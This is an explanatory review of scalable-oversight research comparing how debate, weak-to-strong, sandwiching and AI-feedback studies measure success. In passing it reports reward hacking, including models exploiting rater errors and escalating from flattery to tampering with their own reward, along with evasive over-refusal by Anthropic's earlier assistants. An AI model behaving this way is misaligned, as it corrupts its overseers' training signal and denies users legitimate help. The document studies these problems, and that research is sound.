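# Incompatible success metrics in research on debate, weak-to-strong training and AI feedback

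## Four research programmes and the units they report

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where the supervisor is less able than the system. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have tried several approaches. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. In weak-to-strong training, a capable model learns from the labels of a less capable one. In human-model collaboration, a person works through a hard question with an AI assistant, in an experimental design called sandwiching. In AI feedback, a model rates outputs in place of people. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists debate, weak-to-strong training and AI feedback as work on the same problem, but all four lines of work report their results in different units.

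### Why human ratings run out

Much of a chat assistant's training consists of rating what it writes. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this. A crowdworker typed a message, saw two replies and picked the more helpful one. In separate sessions, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers trained a second model, the preference model, to predict these choices, then used reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant toward replies that the preference model scored highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), training pipelines still often use RLHF or its AI-feedback variant, although human labels are expensive and machine labels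 can be brittle or exploitable.

RLHF works only as far as the raters can tell a good reply from a bad one. Anthropic's crowdworkers sometimes failed to do this even on everyday questions, and often preferred replies containing web links that led nowhere. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives a much harder case. A future model writes a million lines of complicated code, and a person has to decide whether the code does what the user asked, whether it is safe to run, and whether the model answers questions about it honestly. A high rating may then mean only that the code looks right. Training on such ratings can produce reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting the raters' errors instead of doing the task better. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) adds that such behaviour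 may spread, citing experiments in which language models went from simple exploits, such as flattery, to tampering with their own reward.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image. Others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, are beyond a person's ability but easy to judge on sight. For the hardest tasks, a person cannot judge the result even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle to notice. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) accordingly defines the goal as supervision (labels, reward signals or critiques) that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance.

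That goal is awkward to study because checking a supervisor's verdict requires knowing the right one, and the problem concerns cases where nobody does. Researchers have therefore mostly chosen tasks with known answers and handicapped the supervisor by hiding a text from the judge, using a small model as the teacher, or recruiting people who lack the relevant training.

### How the four approaches work

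Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a game in which two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Each agent's training reward is its chance of winning. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point that is easy to settle, rather than survey every destination. The scheme depends on the claim that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. In a first test on images of handwritten digits, the judge was a weak image classifier that saw only the pixels the agents revealed. When they revealed six,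 debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. It models the human judge as an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only moderately with the size of the question q. On its own, H can answer the problems in the class P. If an agent supplies a candidate solution x for H to check, the question becomes whether some x makes H(q, x) accept, and H can handle the larger class NP. If an opponent can reply with y, the question becomes whether there is an x that H accepts whatever y the opponent gives. With a polynomial number of rounds, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, regardless of how long that takes.

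Counting the primes below an enormous number shows how debate works. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob points to that half. They keep halving the range until a single number is left, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues describe these arguments only as analogies, and researchers still disagree about how much they establish. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to conclude from them that a human judge could supervise a model that solves PSPACE problems, and argues that research on scalable oversight should put learning at its centre.

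Weak-to-strong training leaves the supervisor as weak as before. In the version that Burns and colleagues introduced at OpenAI, a small model stands in for the human supervisor. The researchers fine-tune it on correct answers, have it label new examples, some of them incorrectly, and then fine-tune a much larger model on those labels. The larger model might learn to copy the mistakes, but the researchers hope that it already has the relevant skill from pretraining and that the flawed labels are enough to indicate which skill to use. The first tests covered 22 language benchmarks, chess puzzles, and predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer.

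Human-model collaboration is the simplest of the four: a person questions an AI assistant and then decides. It became a research programme once researchers had a way to test it. Bowman and colleagues, at Anthropic, took up a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra to "sandwich" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. The less capable group tries to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only grade the outcome at the end. For example, non-clinicians might try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice without ever consulting a clinician or the medical literature. Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design for their own experiment, the first of its kind. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and answer labels from existing tests replaced the experts.

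*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), also from Anthropic, introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Training has two stages. First, a model answers a provocative prompt, criticises its answer using a written principle and revises it, and the researchers fine-tune a model on the revisions. Then a feedback model reads pairs of replies together with a principle, drawn at random from a list of 16, and picks the better reply. The researchers train a preference model on these picks and then proceed as in RLHF. The feedback model supplied all the labels for harmlessness, while people still supplied those for helpfulness. After training, crowdworkers talked to the finished models and chose between their replies, and these choices produced the published score.

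### Accuracy, floor and ceiling

Ground truth is the set of known correct answers that experimenters use to score a method. When they have it, the simplest measure is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Kenton and colleagues cut multiple-choice questions down to the right answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer, so blind guessing gives 50%. Bowman and colleagues kept all four options, so guessing gives 25%. A score of 75% is therefore halfway from guessing to a perfect score in the two-option format, and two thirds of the way in the four-option format.

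The floor of a measure is the performance that counts as no success, and the ceiling is the performance that counts as full success. Researchers choose both, and guessing is seldom the most important comparison. In debates with an information asymmetry, where the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot, the natural floor is the judge answering alone without the text, and the natural ceiling is the same judge with the whole text. Kenton and colleagues report both baselines. Their mathematics and logic questions have no hidden text, so this ceiling does not apply to them. In sandwiching, the unaided person is the floor and the expert is the ceiling. The model working alone is also a useful comparison, since a person who does worse with the model than the model does alone has added nothing.

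In weak-to-strong training the floor is the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after fine-tuning on ground truth. Burns and colleagues build both into their unit, performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%. The student has closed half the gap, so PGR is 0.5. With a ceiling of 90%, the same student would have a PGR of 0.33.

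Debate researchers often use another baseline, consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced. A single AI argues for one answer, and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use has the same structure, since one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. In experiments, though, the consultant usually has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believes everything scores 50%. Kenton and colleagues think this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. Finding that debate beats consultancy is therefore a weaker result than finding that it beats the judge working alone.

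### Elo scores

Harmlessness has no answer key. Crowdworkers compare replies from two models and pick one, and researchers fit ratings to the record of wins, using a system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. If D is the first model's rating minus the second's, the share of comparisons that the first model should win is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With equal ratings, D is zero and P is 50%. With a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so P is 1/1.56, or about 64%. A lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 about 91%. Bai and colleagues print the formula in their RLHF paper without the minus sign, which gives the right figure only if D is the other model's lead.

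Inverting the formula gives D = 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P)), which converts any win rate strictly between 0% and 100% into points. For example, crowdworkers preferred one of Anthropic's 2022 assistants to professional writers about 57% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 49 points.

The formula uses only the difference D, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would change no prediction. A single rating therefore means nothing by itself, and the scale has no floor or ceiling. Ratings from separate experiments cannot be compared directly either, because each lead depends on the raters, their instructions and the models included. Kenton and colleagues also compute Elo scores, but theirs measure how well a debater persuades a judge. The shared label can mislead, because a 100-point lead in persuasiveness implies the same win rate as a 100-point lead in harmlessness but has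 little else in common with it.

### What each programme scores

| Programme | What receives the score | Who or what does the scoring | Unit | Ground truth needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | A judge's verdict after the debate | An answer key | Judge accuracy | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | A strong model after training on weak labels | An answer key | PGR | Yes, for the test and for the ceiling |
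| Human-model collaboration | The answers of an assisted person | Experts in the original design, an answer key in practice | Gain in accuracy (sandwiching) | Yes |
| AI feedback | A reply that people prefer to another model's reply | Crowdworkers | Harmlessness preference score (Elo) | No |

The last column is less clear-cut than it looks. When Burns and colleagues test weak-to-strong training on ChatGPT replies, their "ground truth" is a record of human preferences. Such records can be noisy. In Anthropic's RLHF data, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, which Bai and colleagues call poor next to similar projects. In research on AI feedback, Bai and colleagues did test whether models could pick the better reply in 438 pairs with a predetermined answer before training anything, but the harmlessness preference score does not use that test.

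Debate and sandwiching experiments mostly score the supervisor, whose answers may improve without any change to the AI, while weak-to-strong training and AI feedback score a model after training. Julian Michael, who worked on the human debate experiments, said in the 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the studies had shown supervisors becoming more accurate, whereas the aim is to train models to be more accurate. Better supervision should help train more accurate models, but measuring judge accuracy alone is not enough to establish that it does.

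Some researchers in these programmes think a shared test is possible. Burns and colleagues suggest that their setup could compare different kinds of oversight methods, and Kenton and colleagues say that sandwiching could in principle evaluate weak-to-strong training. But the published results use four different units, which raises two questions. The first is whether the units can be converted into one another, so that a given Elo lead corresponds to a particular PGR or gain in judge accuracy. The second is whether readers can tell from the published numbers which approach works. Even a perfect conversion would leave the second question partly open, because the experiments also differ in their tasks, their models and the size of the gap between supervisor and system.

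## Sandwiching: how much a model helps non-experts

When Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, no AI system was broadly more able than people, but some already held more information about particular subjects than most people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, had learned from a great deal of medical writing but tended to answer health questions like a random internet user. Cotra wanted to know whether people who had less information about a subject than the model could still get expert-quality work from it. For example, people who cannot program might train a model to write short functions, or people who barely know French might train one to translate into French.

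Bowman and colleagues describe the full design as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try ways of supervising the model until they are convinced that it does the task reliably. The experts then compare the model's behaviour with that of a model they supervised themselves. In the outer loop, the researchers change the supervision method and run the inner loop again. They want a method that works on the first attempt, because once a system surpasses all experts, none will be able to catch its mistakes.

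### The 2022 test

Their own experiment was much smaller. It used an answer key instead of experts, and participants could not retrain the model, so the inner loop was a conversation about one multiple-choice question. Half of the participants worked on MMLU, a collection of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. Many of the questions need specialist knowledge. The other half worked on QuALITY, which asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. An educated reader can normally answer these questions after 15 to 30 minutes with the story, so Bowman and colleagues made the task hard by allowing only five minutes.

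The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter chat model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. In the QuALITY task it was given the full text of the story, but the instructions warned participants that copying its answers would get them less than three quarters of the questions right. Participants could question it however they liked and reset the conversation, which was useful because the assistant rarely contradicted its earlier mistakes. On MMLU, they found it helpful to ask for definitions and single facts first, then ask about each option in a separate true-or-false question. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the story for them.

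Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited ten people, five for each task. Each answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. The results leave out one person from each group.

| Who answers | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone (average) | 57.2% (±5 to ±10) | 48.6% (±5 to ±10) |
| Four people alone, voting | 66.0% (±9) | 50.0% (±10) |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
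| Model, shown five solved questions first | 61.9% | not tested |
| Model, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model (average) | 75.4% (±4 to ±8) | 76.8% (±4 to ±8) |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% (±8) | 86.0% (±7) |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Bowman and colleagues published no margins of error for these accuracies, so the table gives rough 95% margins based on the sample sizes. For individuals, the smaller margin treats all 400 answers as independent, while the larger one assumes that four people's answers to a question carry no more information than one person's. Neither accounts for how much the results might have differed with another four people. The model's scores are more precise because they come from the full validation sets.

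Bowman and colleagues excluded the two people who had scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY unaided, better than the model's best results, because sandwiching requires participants who lack something the model can supply. Including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%. The experiment also departed from the design by showing participants the correct answer after each question, which a supervisor of a superhuman system could not expect. This probably mattered little, because accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

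Participants also became more confident with the assistant, sometimes without good reason. Average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. When the vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. This overconfidence is a serious weakness in a method meant to show non-experts when they can trust a model.

### Three gains from one experiment

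A "sandwiching gain" can mean the improvement over the person alone, the improvement over the model alone, or progress towards the experts, which is easiest to state as the distance left. The same accuracies give all three, here in percentage points, with the model's best result standing for the model alone:

| Comparison | MMLU, individuals | MMLU, voting | QuALITY, individuals | QuALITY, voting |
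|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement over people alone | 18.2 | 12.0 | 28.2 | 36.0 |
| Improvement over the model alone | 9.8 | 12.4 | 9.9 | 19.1 |
| Distance left to the experts | 14.6 | 12.0 | 16.7 | 7.5 |

The assistant improved individuals' scores over their own unaided scores far more on QuALITY than on MMLU. Their margin over the model alone was about the same on both tasks, and they remained slightly further below the experts on QuALITY. When groups voted, the results were better on QuALITY by all three comparisons. Bowman and colleagues report in their introduction that assisted people beat the model by about 10 points and their own unaided performance by up to 36, but the first figure is for individuals and the second is for groups that voted.

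The improvement over an unaided person includes whatever that person could have gained by copying the model's answers. On QuALITY, the improvement was 28.2 points, but the model's best score was already 18.3 points above the unaided person's, so only 9.9 points exceed what copying could have achieved. On MMLU, copying could have gained 8.4 points, and people using the model gained another 9.8. The difference in improvement between the two benchmarks therefore comes almost entirely from QuALITY's five-minute limit, which left unaided people with a very low score.

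The improvement over the model alone depends on how hard the researchers try to get good answers from the model. Individuals using the model scored 18.2 points higher on MMLU and 17.6 points higher on QuALITY than the model did when asked directly, nearly twice their gains over its best results. Those 10-point gains over the best results are only just distinguishable from zero under the wider margin of error of about 8 points.

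The gap between non-experts and experts is the measure closest to what Cotra meant. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) also uses the gap between non-expert and expert supervision to measure an oversight method. It applies sandwiching to users who lack the expertise to specify or check software. But in the 2022 experiment, this gap is the weakest of the three numbers because no experts took part. The 90% for MMLU is the test creators' guess at how a committee of experts would do, and the 93.5% for QuALITY is the best known result for a team of people reading without a time limit. Both figures describe groups, so it is fairer to compare them with the voting scores.

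### What the people contributed

When people working with a model outperform the model alone, they have added something, but they have not necessarily caught the model's mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations from the 2022 experiment. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and a replication by the original team found a larger difference (3.6 and 5.8). QuALITY showed no such pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that on MMLU people often answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. This strategy can outperform both the person alone and the model alone without anyone evaluating the model's reasoning, but it stops working once the model knows everything the person knows. The evidence is only suggestive, since hard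 questions would lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers whatever strategy people used.

For a follow-up, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions with help from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which on its own got exactly three of the four right (75%). Participants' accuracy rose from 55% (95% confidence interval 51–58%) before they talked with the model to 71% (68–74%) afterwards. Their final accuracy was therefore 16 points higher than their unaided accuracy but 4 points lower than the model's. People who first read the model's arguments for both answers reached 73% (69–77%), compared with 69% (65–73%) for those who did not.

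In a second study, 106 freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. They scored 74%, or 73% if GPT-4 had also suggested what to look up. A comparison group of only ten people who searched the web without any AI also scored 73%, so GPT-4 gave participants almost no advantage over people working without it. Researching the questions made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

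### Teams with newer models

Human-AI teams often do worse than the model alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, most of them with systems older than today's language models. The teams beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of whichever partner was better. Where the AI was the stronger partner, the team fell 0.54 short of it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites a 2024 study by Goh and colleagues, in which doctors' median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

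*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, divided the questions between people and an AI fact-checker instead of having them work on every question together. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model was accurate. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, individual raters 75.1% and raters voting together 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the raters' vote was right 71.3% of the time. Handing those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Also showing them the evidence the fact-checker had found, without its verdict, raised it to 91.3%.

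That is 3.6 points better than the AI alone, a rare result when the AI is the stronger partner. The improvement depended on hiding the AI's verdicts and explanations, because raters who saw them relied on them too much. It also faded, because the evidence stopped helping raters as they gained practice.

The approach has worked less well on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini and non-expert raters on 952 questions about general knowledge, long texts, deception and other subjects. The model scored 68.9% and the raters' vote 49.9%. Dividing the questions between the model and the raters by confidence scored 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish this 0.4-point gain from chance. The raters were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which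 ones. In a separate test on questions where the model was unsure, the raters saw the two answers it rated most likely. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

The largest study so far uses tasks closer to real oversight, such as recognising deceptive replies and unsafe plans. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Groups of three people voting without AI help were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. Because the groups and the model made different mistakes, someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%.

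None of the methods tested came close to that. People who chose among Sonnet's three likeliest answers scored 61.7%, below both Sonnet and the unaided groups. People who worked through subtasks that Gemini had already mostly answered scored 64.5%, about a point better than Gemini alone. Across 260 ways of dividing the items between people and models, the best rule for each was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two alone.

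Accuracy changed more on the items the models got wrong than it did on average. On the items Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time unaided and 20.6% after seeing its suggestions. On those Gemini got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues have no record of assigning people to the conditions at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the fall. If the models' help caused the fall, it made people worse overseers even where their overall accuracy rose, because oversight is most needed where the model is wrong.

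### Why a sandwiching result expires

The 2022 gains were measured with one assistant on two tests, and models have since improved a great deal. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini alone scored 80.6% on a hard subset of QuALITY. That is higher than the average person's score with Anthropic's assistant in 2022, although the questions were not the same.

Sandwiching no longer applies once a model beats the experts on a task. Suppose a model scores 95% on MMLU, where the estimate for experts is 90%. A person who copied every answer would improve on the unaided 57.2% by almost 38 points, twice the gain that Bowman and colleagues measured, without supervising anything. The improvement over the model would be zero, and the distance to the experts would be negative. Experts could no longer serve as the final check, because they would mark some of the model's correct answers as wrong. Researchers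 could still score the answers with an independent answer key, but they would have no better human supervision to compare the results with.

Researchers respond by moving to harder tasks. Xu and colleagues left a set of factual questions out of their combined human-AI tests because GPT-5-mini already answered 98.3% of them correctly. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty benchmarks and kept only those on which their screening model scored below 70%. They most often rejected a benchmark because models had nearly mastered it. For example, accuracy was 95.8% on a test of finding hidden backdoors in code. This selection leaves people room to contribute, but it also partly explains why people and AI performed almost equally well in that study. Gains on the tasks that pass such screening cannot be compared with the 2022 gains on MMLU and QuALITY to measure progress, because the people, the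 model and the questions have all changed.

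## Harmlessness preference scores for AI feedback

Sandwiching experiments need an answer key, but there is none for harmlessness in conversation. Researchers who train models with AI feedback have often used Elo scores instead.

The best-known of these scores come from the Constitutional AI paper of December 2022, in which Bai and colleagues tried to fix a fault in Anthropic's previous assistant. Crowdworkers had rewarded that assistant for responding evasively to harmful messages. It also learned to refuse controversial questions, and after one objectionable message it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

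### From written principles to a trained assistant

Training begins with a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply. In its critique, the model writes that breaking into the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The researchers next instruct it to rewrite the reply, and the new version advises the user not to do it. The user's message and the rewritten reply become a training example.

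Bai and colleagues ran this procedure on 182,831 provocative prompts, of which people wrote 42,496 and a model wrote the rest. The response to each prompt went through four rounds of critique and revision, each using a randomly chosen principle. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful replies. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and with large models, skipping them made no noticeable difference to how harmless the revisions were.

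The next stage, RLAIF, differs from RLHF only in where the preference labels come from. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLHF as relying on P_human(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x), the probability that a person prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂ after prompt x. RLAIF substitutes P_AI(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x), the probability that a model prefers y₁. The result depends on how closely the model's preferences match people's and on how any remaining bias affects training.

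In Constitutional AI, the model from the first stage writes two replies, and the feedback model compares them using one of the 16 principles. One principle is to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers record the probability that the feedback model assigns to each option, so a label might be 70/30. These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. In another version, the feedback model reasons step by step before answering. It then assigned almost all the probability to one option in nearly every comparison, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Without that limit, the trained assistant gave more extreme replies.

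The preference model learned from 182,831 of these AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Too much reinforcement learning against its scores led to mild reward hacking. The assistant became overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to them.

### What the crowdworkers compared

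The researchers based their Elo scores on the judgments of crowdworkers, who chose between two models' replies at each turn of a conversation. They could have estimated the scores from the preference model alone, since one unit of its score corresponds to about 174 Elo points. They didn't because Bai and colleagues had found in their earlier RLHF paper that preference model scores become unreliable when training pushes them very high. The published ratings are based on 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, and cover 24 snapshots of models of various sizes, saved at various points in training.

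Crowdworkers rated the models trained with AI feedback as the most harmless, followed by the model that had learned harmlessness from human labels, the model fine-tuned only on revisions, and the model trained with RLHF only to be helpful. When the feedback model reasoned step by step, the assistant seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. At any given level of helpfulness, AI feedback produced a less harmful assistant than human feedback did.

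Bai and colleagues plotted the ratings on graphs but described only their order in the text, so the paper's main result is a ranking without stated gaps between the ratings. Based on the number of comparisons, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two snapshots would be roughly 35 points if crowdworkers compared all pairs equally often and every choice was independent. A snapshot with a 35-point lead would win 55% of comparisons.

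The ranking also does not isolate the effect of replacing human labels with AI labels. The models trained with AI feedback started from the model fine-tuned on revisions, while those trained with human feedback started from a plain pretrained model. The two kinds of label also rewarded different behaviour, since the human labels were collected when crowdworkers favoured evasive replies, and some of the written principles behind the AI labels discouraged preachy or accusatory replies.

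The separate accuracy test had 438 questions, each with two replies to choose from. Anthropic researchers had written 221 of them for an earlier project, but models now answered well over 90% of those correctly, so the researchers added 217 harder ones. These were mostly about subtle harms, and in some of them an evasive reply was the wrong answer. Language models did much better on the full set when they reasoned step by step. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, approached the accuracy of preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the trend suggested that still larger models would match them.

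The answer key records the researchers' own judgements, which other people do not always share. In their RLHF paper, Bai and colleagues cite an average human score of 75% on the original questions, compared with 86% for their preference model. The test also measures the model that gives the feedback, not the assistant trained on it. Its score is closer to judge accuracy in debate than to the harmlessness preference score, and the Constitutional AI paper does not establish how many Elo points a given gain in accuracy adds.

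### How an instruction changed the ratings

Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers in the tests behind the 2022 ratings to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. In their earlier work, they had asked only for the more harmless one. Under the new instructions, an assistant that refused to discuss a sensitive subject could lose to one that explained its objections, even if neither reply was harmful.

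Among the models trained on human feedback, the gap in harmlessness between the purely helpful model and the one also trained to be harmless was much smaller than in the earlier paper, probably in part because of the new instruction. Bai and colleagues consider the instruction the main cause, and think it raised the purely helpful model's rating and lowered that of the more evasive model. They had also switched from workers recruited on Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk to workers from Surge AI, so the instruction may not account for the whole change.

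The harmlessness rating of the model trained on human harmlessness labels fell late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that the model was becoming more evasive, which its labels had rewarded. For a second measure, crowdworkers had tried to provoke a single model and rated their success from 0 to 4, and the researchers trained a language model to predict these ratings. On 64 hand-picked prompts, the predicted harmfulness of the same assistant fell steadily, even while its harmlessness rating was falling.

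Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, found a stronger version of this conflict. They trained three 175-billion-parameter models to test whether the single principle "do what's best for humanity" could replace a long list of principles. The first model used the ordinary constitution and human labels for helpfulness, the second used the single principle and human labels for helpfulness, and the third used only the single principle.

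After 250 steps of reinforcement learning, the model trained on the single principle alone matched the one trained on the ordinary constitution in crowdworkers' harmlessness ratings. With further training it became evasive, and its rating dropped because Kundu and colleagues had also told crowdworkers to penalise evasion. Yet it appeared to be the most harmless of the three models on the scale from 0 to 4. Kundu and colleagues conclude that the two measures capture distinct notions of harm and need not be correlated. A developer could report the same training run as a success or a failure, depending on which measure they chose.

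Factors other than wording also influence the ratings. In their RLHF paper, Bai and colleagues found that some of their models' ratings were closer together than in a 2021 experiment with similar models. They attributed this mainly to a change in how the models sampled words, but suggested that crowdworkers may also have changed or come to expect better replies.

Even the zero point differs between papers. Bai and colleagues set it at the model fine-tuned on revisions, whereas Kundu and colleagues set it at a partly trained helpful model. Because the scale has no ceiling, two models that never gave a harmful reply could still receive different ratings because of their tone or openness.

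### What a 22-point lead means

Small differences in Elo scores can look more impressive than they are. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The researchers turned the most widely supported proposals into a constitution and trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own constitution, keeping everything else the same. Crowdworkers then compared the two models with each other and with Claude Instant 1.2, an existing Anthropic model whose rating the researchers set to zero.

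On harmlessness, the model with the public's constitution scored 0 (±8.9) and the one with Anthropic's scored 22 (±8.9). A 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. One table in the paper labels these figures as harmfulness, which would reverse the result, but in the text a higher score is better.

Huang and colleagues call the 22-point lead "only just" statistically significant, but it may be due to chance. They collected 500 comparisons for each pair of models. With three models and that many comparisons, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two ratings is about 25 points, even if every choice is independent. This suggests that the published ±8.9 is a standard error. Huang and colleagues conclude that people found little difference between the models in helpfulness or harmlessness.

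### AI labels against human labels

The Constitutional AI paper left open whether AI labels are as good as human ones. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested this at Google with models from the PaLM 2 family, which newer models have long since replaced. They trained small models in two ways that differed only in the source of the preference labels, which were either existing human judgements or the judgements of a larger PaLM 2 model. The baseline was the same small model before reinforcement learning. Human evaluators ranked the outputs on two tasks, with these win rates:

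| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against the baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against the baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human feedback was statistically significant. Models trained with either kind of feedback tended to write longer replies than the baseline, which can sway evaluators, but they still beat the baseline after a correction for length. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

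For harmless dialogue, the study had evaluators judge each reply separately as harmless or harmful. It dropped win rates because many pairs of replies were equally safe, so evaluators could not sensibly rank them. The share of harmless replies was 88% with AI feedback, 76% with human feedback and 64% for the baseline. This harmless rate has a clear minimum and maximum, but evasive replies can count as harmless.

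These rates show how much a rule for breaking ties can affect an Elo score. If the two trained models' verdicts were independent of each other, both replies would be harmless in about 67% of pairs (0.88 × 0.76), and the winner of those pairs would depend on an instruction about evasiveness. If crowdworkers instead always preferred a harmless reply to a harmful one and split all ties evenly, the AI-feedback model would win 56% of comparisons, a lead of about 42 Elo points. If the researchers discarded the ties, it would win 70%, a lead of about 146 points, even though both models would be exactly as safe as before.

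Lee and colleagues also varied the quality of the labels. On summaries, their largest labelling model agreed with human preferences 78.0% of the time and their smallest 62.7%. The assistant trained on the smallest model's labels still beat the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the one trained on the largest model's labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another test, the more accurate of two sets of labels produced a significantly better assistant. Label accuracy therefore seems to matter, but it poorly predicts how much people will prefer the trained model.

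Later reviews accept the basic finding with reservations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue at much lower cost. It adds that bias or overconfidence in the judging model can distort what the trained model learns, so many developers keep some human supervision. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human labels as noisy but relatively unbiased, and AI labels as consistent but biased. It also cites work in which AI feedback made models more harmless but sometimes less correct. A harmlessness preference score could miss that loss because crowdworkers do not check the facts.

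Matching human feedback is also a limited achievement for scalable oversight, because people can already read two short summaries and choose the better one.

### Misbehaviour rates in 2026

Anthropic's constitution has since grown from a list of principles into a long description of the values and behaviour the company wants. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that it plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic's tests have also changed, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models misbehave in fictional situations that tempt them to.

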